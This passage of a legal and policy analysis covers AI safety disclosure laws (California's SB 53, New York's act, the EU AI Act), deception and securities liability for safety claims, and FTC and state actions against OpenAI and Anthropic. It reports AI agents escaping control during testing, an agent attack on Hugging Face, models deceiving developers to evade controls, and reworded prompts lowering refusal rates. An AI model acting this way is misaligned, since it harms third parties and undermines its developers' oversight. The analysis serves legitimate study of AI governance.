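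The public will also learn little about models that companies use only internally. State officials receive summaries of the risks from these models, but SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests. California will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. A company that removes information from a public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check whether the reason was genuine.

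### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers launch posts and interviews as well as official documents. New York adopted the same wording.

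The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. The law's ban on false claims would therefore not normally cover a false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers' mental health, though other laws might.

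The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. In the hypothetical case, the developer compared its model with practising virologists and announced that it had found no significant biological risk. If its staff had warned before launch that beginners were the right comparison, the company would have trouble defending the statement as reasonable. If several independent experts had approved the comparison, its defence would be much stronger.

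Smaller frontier developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk either, but the fines in both state laws apply only to large ones.

A ban on lying also makes silence more informative, since unravelling works only when sellers cannot lie. SB 53 brings the market somewhat closer to that condition for catastrophic risks, but only if companies expect to be caught lying. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models include no similar ban on misleading the public, although the European Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

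### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to delay a model by at least 30 days if it passes a certain hacking test, and another promises to "take appropriate steps". If both release such a model after a week, the first has clearly broken its framework and can be fined under SB 53, while the second has probably complied. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers, deadlines and words like "always" from its framework.

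A company can also change a promise that becomes inconvenient. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so it could release a model under the new version before publishing it.

SB 53 limits vagueness by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of internal use. But a framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" them. New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them, and lets a new state office write further rules. This could reduce vagueness further, although a long description can still avoid firm promises. Europe's Code goes further and calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached.

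*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements SB 53. Requiring more detail has a drawback, because a company may keep running a test that has become useless if dropping it would look like a retreat. A rule could reduce that problem by requiring companies to state their current commitments exactly and to announce changes before they take effect.

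### Employees who report a danger

Some misleading claims can be detected only by people inside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

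Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

Suppose a tester tells the attorney general that managers deleted a failed test, and the company dismisses her two months later. In court she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because an employee usually cannot see why her managers made a decision, while the company has the records. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal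 fees.

California employees outside this group still have the state's general protection when they report a breach of SB 53. The special protection is most useful when a practice is dangerous but legal. It also partly makes up for vague frameworks, since a tester can report a serious danger even if the company never promised to prevent it.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

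### What a fine would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day and $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, it would take the company about eight minutes to bring in enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million, and about 23 minutes to cover New York's $3 million. If sales continued at that rate for a full year, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

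SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted 50 misleading statements separately, the maximum would be $50 million, which Anthropic would still earn in less than seven hours. Suppose a promised test would delay a model by a week and cost its developer $50 million in sales. A developer that cared only about profit would skip the test, even if it was certain to be caught and fined $1 million for a single violation.

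Other consequences could be more expensive than fines. An investigation can expose internal messages of interest to customers, journalists and injured people's lawyers. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it files a statement of its ownership and contacts and pays its share of the new office's costs. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which would cost far more than a Californian fine.

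### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over the misbehaviour safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" because of the model's High rating for cyberattacks. But Gallagher notes that OpenAI conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

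*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring no extra protection for the model, because tests indicated that the model could not work independently for long periods. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

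Under SB 53, OpenAI could defend itself against a claim that it misled the public about complying by showing that it had misread the ambiguous passage honestly and reasonably. This good-faith exception does not apply to a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. For that claim, it would have to show that its reading was correct, or at least that the passage did not clearly require more. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

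The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Three of the four categories of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether a break-in at another company meets that test.

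Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which the company had previously opposed. The change of mind may have been sincere, but it also made commercial sense, because OpenAI was already paying for stronger safeguards after the hack and a tougher law could make its rivals pay for them too.

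California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November under two older and broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and that the state also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

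OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that California would have no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These cases support that objection, since the Midas Project found its evidence in a public system card and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, are one attempt to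 close this gap.

Europe has had less time to build a record, because the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The Commission can also require these developers to hand over documents and answer questions, and can test a model itself if the answers are not enough. New York cannot enforce its act until January.

### The case for common rules

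Suppose two developers have safeguards that fail in 2 per cent of tests, and either would lose $30 million in sales if it alone published the figure. If the law makes both publish, neither gains an advantage over the other. A third developer whose safeguards fail in 6 per cent of tests would still lose customers, which is how disclosure should work. Common rules therefore remove the penalty that competition would otherwise impose on honest companies for publishing first.

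The argument holds only if buyers can compare results. California's legislature wrote that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests. A company that tests its safeguards more rigorously may therefore publish a worse number. The same difficulty arises with a national law that OpenAI proposed in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the proposal lists comparable reports and outside audits as duties, even though both depend on other things being in place first.

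Critics object that the laws produce paperwork, and some of the required facts, such as a developer's web address, are trivial. But a system card can serve as the required report, so companies that already publish good cards have little to add. OpenAI also wrote a single framework for both California and Europe.

The $500 million threshold removes most of the grounds for objecting that such laws entrench established companies, although a company just above it has nearly the same duties as one a hundred times larger. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

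Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. So far the conflict is small, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both California's deadline and New York's. It would grow if states began to require different tests. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic would have preferred a national law to separate state laws, but supported SB 53 because AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one.

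Congress could settle the matter by passing a national law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept a federal incident report if the federal rules are at least as strict. It also prevents Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to block one. California Attorney General Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,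 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues published their advice on implementing it.

The effect of federal pre-emption on safety claims would depend on the law that replaced the state ones. A national version of SB 53 would give developers one set of deadlines, but it would remove the only compulsory audits if it also overrode Illinois's law. A national law that blocked state rules without requiring any disclosure would let companies stop publishing safety disclosures when a rival stopped.

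## Liability for misleading safety claims

A developer that no disclosure law covers can still be sued over what it says about safety. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors apply to AI companies too. They also cover claims outside SB 53's ban on false statements, such as a claim that a chatbot is suitable for children.

### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of consumer protection law in the United States. Congress banned deceptive practices without defining them precisely, so the FTC (1983) set out a test in a letter to a congressional committee. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled.

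The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim gives, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. A claim also has to be clear to its intended audience, whether that is specialists reading a system card or parents reading a web page. Business customers have the same protection, and Mondaq reports that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated claims for AI products involved claims made to other businesses.

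The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because a company is unlikely to advertise something it expects buyers to ignore. It also considers claims material if they significantly involve health or safety. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that a false claim about whether its model would help a stranger build a weapon was not material because its customers never cared.

A company can break the law even if its claim turns out to be true. Under the substantiation rule, which the FTC reaffirmed in a policy attached to a 1984 decision, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would expect. An advertiser that says something like "tests prove" must have at least the evidence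 it claims to have. If a developer claims in March that a filter works but first tests it in May, the claim is still a violation even if the filter passes, though the FTC may decide not to sue.

The FTC is more cautious about suing when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller that wants repeat customers then has little reason to lie. This argument is weak for AI safety claims, because customers usually cannot judge how safe an AI system is.

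### Applying the test to three sentences

The claim "Safety is our priority" is mostly sales talk, or puffery, which the FTC generally leaves alone because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. It is also partly an opinion, and the FTC can act against an opinion that the company does not honestly hold. The claim would therefore be riskier if the company had told staff in an internal message that the launch date mattered more than the safety tests. Adding "which is why we test every model for three months" would also make it riskier, because a reader could check that statement against the company's records.

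A company that says "In our tests, the model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks" is making a factual claim, so it needs to have run the tests and to report them without misleading readers. Suppose the model refused 297 of 300 plainly worded requests, but only 240 of 300 after testers reworded them. The 99 per cent figure would be accurate for the first set, but many reasonable readers would take it to cover attackers who try more than one wording, and the company would know that the model did much worse on reworded requests.

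"We will not release a model that could help build a biological weapon until we have adequate safeguards" is a promise. It is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after deciding to drop it. A company that makes a promise sincerely and later withdraws it openly is in a much better legal position, though a customer who paid in advance because of the promise may still have a complaint. A company accused of breaking this promise could also argue that its safeguards were "adequate".

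Exceptions to a promise need to be easy to find. The summary of Anthropic's scaling policy once made a promise that appeared unconditional, while a footnote made an exception for competitors' behaviour. In an ordinary advertisement, a footnote might not have been enough to correct the impression that the promise was unconditional. However, a safety framework is a long policy document with more expert readers, and the FTC has not accused Anthropic of deceiving anyone with its policy.

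The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its general powers. It can order the company to stop, then seek fines if the company disobeys. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier FTC privacy order. A first order against an AI developer might therefore cost it little immediately but make its later safety claims much riskier.

### The FTC inquiry

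On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that tests both companies' models. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. That summer's incidents may have widened the investigation, but they were probably not its only cause.

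The business magazine Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the FTC wanted to know whether AI companies had misled consumers about the harm their systems could do. A senior official said the agency saw a clear need for an investigation when it noticed AI executives' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Such warnings do not by themselves show that a company deceived its customers. An executive can believe without contradiction that today's chatbot is safe for homework and that a much more capable successor could be catastrophic. The conflict would be more serious if the company reassured customers about a danger its staff had already found in the product on sale.

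On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes the agency confirming that it was looking into potential consumer protection violations. According to Infobae, which cites Axios, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material. The FTC could use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time.

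On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but did not name them. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not say whether they included OpenAI's executives. When Infobae reported the demand, the agency had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and no later step appears to have become public by early December.

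The FTC has not accused OpenAI, Anthropic or METR of breaking the law, or publicly identified a safety claim it considers false. METR's position is especially unclear because it sells no chatbot to consumers. It has investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the FTC may mainly want evidence from it.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that records of the incidents showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own. His remark suggests that he may not accept an agent's unexpected behaviour as an excuse from the people who built and ran it.

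### Why a prospectus is riskier than a blog post

Safety claims can also mislead investors. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If Anthropic hid a test result that implied a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would halve its value, the expected loss would be about $32 billion at its first-day value of $1.27 trillion. Investors would surely want to know about that. But a danger that would fall almost entirely on outsiders and cost the company little might not be material.

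A prospectus is the main part of a longer filing called the registration statement. Investors who sue over a registration statement have to prove much less than those who sue over a blog post.

| | Blog post or interview | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Rule 10b-5, under a 1934 act | Section 11 of a 1933 act |
| Company's state of mind | Investor must show that it lied or was reckless | Irrelevant to the company's liability |
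| Reliance on the statement | Investor must prove it or persuade the court to presume it | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | Investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | Company must prove that something else did |
| Silence | Usually lawful unless it makes another statement misleading | Unlawful if it omits a material fact that the rules require |

The stricter rule makes sense because people buying shares in a new listing have no trading history to consult and depend heavily on the company's own account. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company doesn't have that defense, so an honest mistake about a safeguard could make it liable.

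Damages can be large, although buyers can recover no more than their loss measured from the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $63 and the company could show that other news had caused only half the fall, it could owe up to $10 a share, or $9.8 billion. The total would be lower if some buyers had sold earlier at a profit or could not trace their shares to the offering. Even a tenth of $9.8 billion would be hundreds of times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

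In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a company's forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have little public record for judging a company's optimism. Suppose a company wrote, "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models." The safe harbour could cover that sentence in a later annual report but not in the prospectus for its first share sale. Courts can still excuse a forecast in such a prospectus if specific warnings made the risk clear.

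Neither protection covers a false statement about the present, such as "we test every model before release". The federal appeals court for the western states has held that a company may also deceive investors by warning of a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. For example, a prospectus warning that models "could" escape from tests could be misleading if they had already done so and the company did not disclose it there.

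OpenAI has not yet issued a prospectus, so Section 11 does not apply to its claims. Rule 10b-5 does cover OpenAI's private share sales, so its investors can sue if the company deceives them.

### What regulators have punished so far

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has mostly pursued people who claimed to have AI that did not exist. The SEC (2024) announced that two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 for telling clients they were using AI in ways they were not. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia had claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big".

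Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) found no SEC actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. In one, the SEC alleged that the trading platform Cryptoaiml advertised signals with 98 per cent accuracy but never traded. In another, it alleged that TSAI Pro rented out trading bots that did not exist.

The third case, against GenesisAI, a start-up building a marketplace for AI models, is closer to a dispute over exaggeration. The SEC alleged that the company misled investors about its likely revenue, its value and a customer waiting list that did not exist. Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors* reports that GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million and that the SEC accused it of negligence. Its former chief executive settled, with a civil penalty of $50,000.

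It is relatively easy to prove that a company invented a product, because investigators can look for the supposed trading bot and find nothing, but experts could argue for months about whether 300 tests justified calling a model safe. Mondaq counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do. In these and the SEC's cases, neither agency seems to have punished a frontier developer for overstating a model's safety.

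Securities law can apply to misleading safety claims, as a case from another industry shows. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Boeing had publicly reassured people about the aircraft although, according to the SEC, an internal review had found that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety issue. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. A similar case against an AI developer would probably also need an internal document that contradicted the public claim.

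### State and private lawsuits

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes that the attorneys general came from both major parties. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Several complaints focus on OpenAI's alleged marketing of the chatbot as safe for children under 13.

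Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also allege OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. This allegation is the part of the case most relevant to system cards. To prove it, the states would have to show what consumers thought OpenAI was promising and how the actual testing fell short. Whether testing is "adequate" is a matter of judgement, so a specific claim, such as how long the tests lasted, would be easier to challenge.

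OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Arab News points out that all the states' examples may predate it. The new version could affect what changes a court orders, but it would not make an earlier false claim true. Responding to a suit Florida filed in June, OpenAI said it had "put in place industry-leading protections and policies", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. In an advertisement, "industry-leading" might count as puffery, unless readers took it to mean that OpenAI had compared its protections with its rivals'.

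The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards. Those restrictions would probably be harder to win than a fine, because the court would be regulating AI research through a consumer protection case. The suits are less than two months old, and their allegations are unproven, as are those in California's separate suit of 16 November. Any payments could be large. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims about teenagers' addiction to social media, though those claims concerned much more than misleading statements.

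Families and other individuals have also sued OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* described seven suits filed in California courts in November 2025, which accused the company of negligence, wrongful death and releasing GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. Dozens of private suits were pending by October 2026. Most of the known suits seem to be based on how OpenAI designed the product and what it failed to prevent, not on false safety claims. Customers who sue over a false claim usually have to show that it influenced them, and few people read a system card before using a chatbot.

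The Lanham Act, a federal trademark law, also lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising takes business from it. This supports the hopeful view that competitors will expose one another's false claims. But a company that sues may have to hand over its own records on the same subject, which could deter developers that make similar claims. Developers can instead complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body. Its decisions are not binding, but regulators and lawyers can cite them, according to Mondaq.

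### Does liability teach companies to say less?

Suppose a developer publishes 40 test results, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $100 million. The expected cost of publishing them is $20 million. A rival that publishes only "we take safety seriously" avoids that cost, because the sentence is probably puffery. Silence is often legal too. In its 1983 letter, the FTC accepted that some omissions are not deceptive even when the missing information would help consumers.

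Research on company accounts partly supports this objection. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that companies announced large negative earnings surprises early about 25 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for other results. Fear of lawsuits may explain this, since a company that has already warned investors is harder to accuse of hiding bad news. The pressure to disclose early is probably weaker for AI safety, because a failed safety test may never become public, while profits become public every quarter whatever a company does.

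Deception law punishes misleading claims, not bad results. A developer that accurately reports a 6 per cent failure rate therefore faces less risk of FTC action than one that writes "our safeguards stop attackers". A company's lawyers may remove the slogan and keep the number. Companies also have a reason to run tests, because the substantiation rule bars them from advertising a safeguard without evidence. If a company drops a claim it could not support, buyers lose no useful information.

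This reply works less well when an injured person sues over the harm itself, because an accurate report of a weakness can be evidence against the company that published it. Lawmakers could limit the use of such reports in court, or protect statements made reasonably and in good faith, as SB 53 does for its own ban on misleading claims. Disclosure laws also make silence less attractive, because a company cannot avoid liability by withholding a result it is legally required to publish.

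Liability could do more damage by discouraging warnings than by discouraging slogans. If executives conclude that talking about extinction led to an FTC investigation, they may keep their fears to themselves, and the public would lose information that is much harder to replace. The FTC could reduce this risk by making clear that it objects to false reassurance and not to honest warnings.

### The charge of selective enforcement

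Critics of the FTC inquiry have reason to worry about political influence. The agency is meant to have five members, no more than three from one party. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that the agency had two Republicans and no Democrats in early December, after President Trump dismissed both Democratic members in 2025. Ferguson also helps lead a White House task force on AI, and the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation. Less than two weeks before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI risks. METR's inclusion therefore looked political to some people, or at least could discourage other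 evaluators from working with developers.

The FTC demanded testimony on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, but this is weak evidence of bias, since the demand had been expected for weeks. The publicity is more unusual, because the FTC's 1984 policy said that inquiries into advertisers' evidence would rarely become public before they ended, as publicity adds little to them. A company can lose customers during a public investigation even if investigators find nothing. But the policy allows announcements when public notice is desirable, and this inquiry may cover much more than advertising.

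Other facts count against the charge. OpenAI received a similar demand for documents on the same day, and both companies had disclosed serious incidents that would interest any consumer regulator. In 2023, under different leadership, the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page request about the risks of its models. California's Democratic attorney general has sued OpenAI over some of the same conduct, so the president's allies are not the only people concerned about these companies.

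The FTC has not named the other companies that received demands, so outsiders cannot yet compare how it treats each one. The evidence of selective enforcement would be stronger if the FTC brought a case against Anthropic over a claim but took no action against a politically favoured rival that had published the same claim with equally poor evidence.
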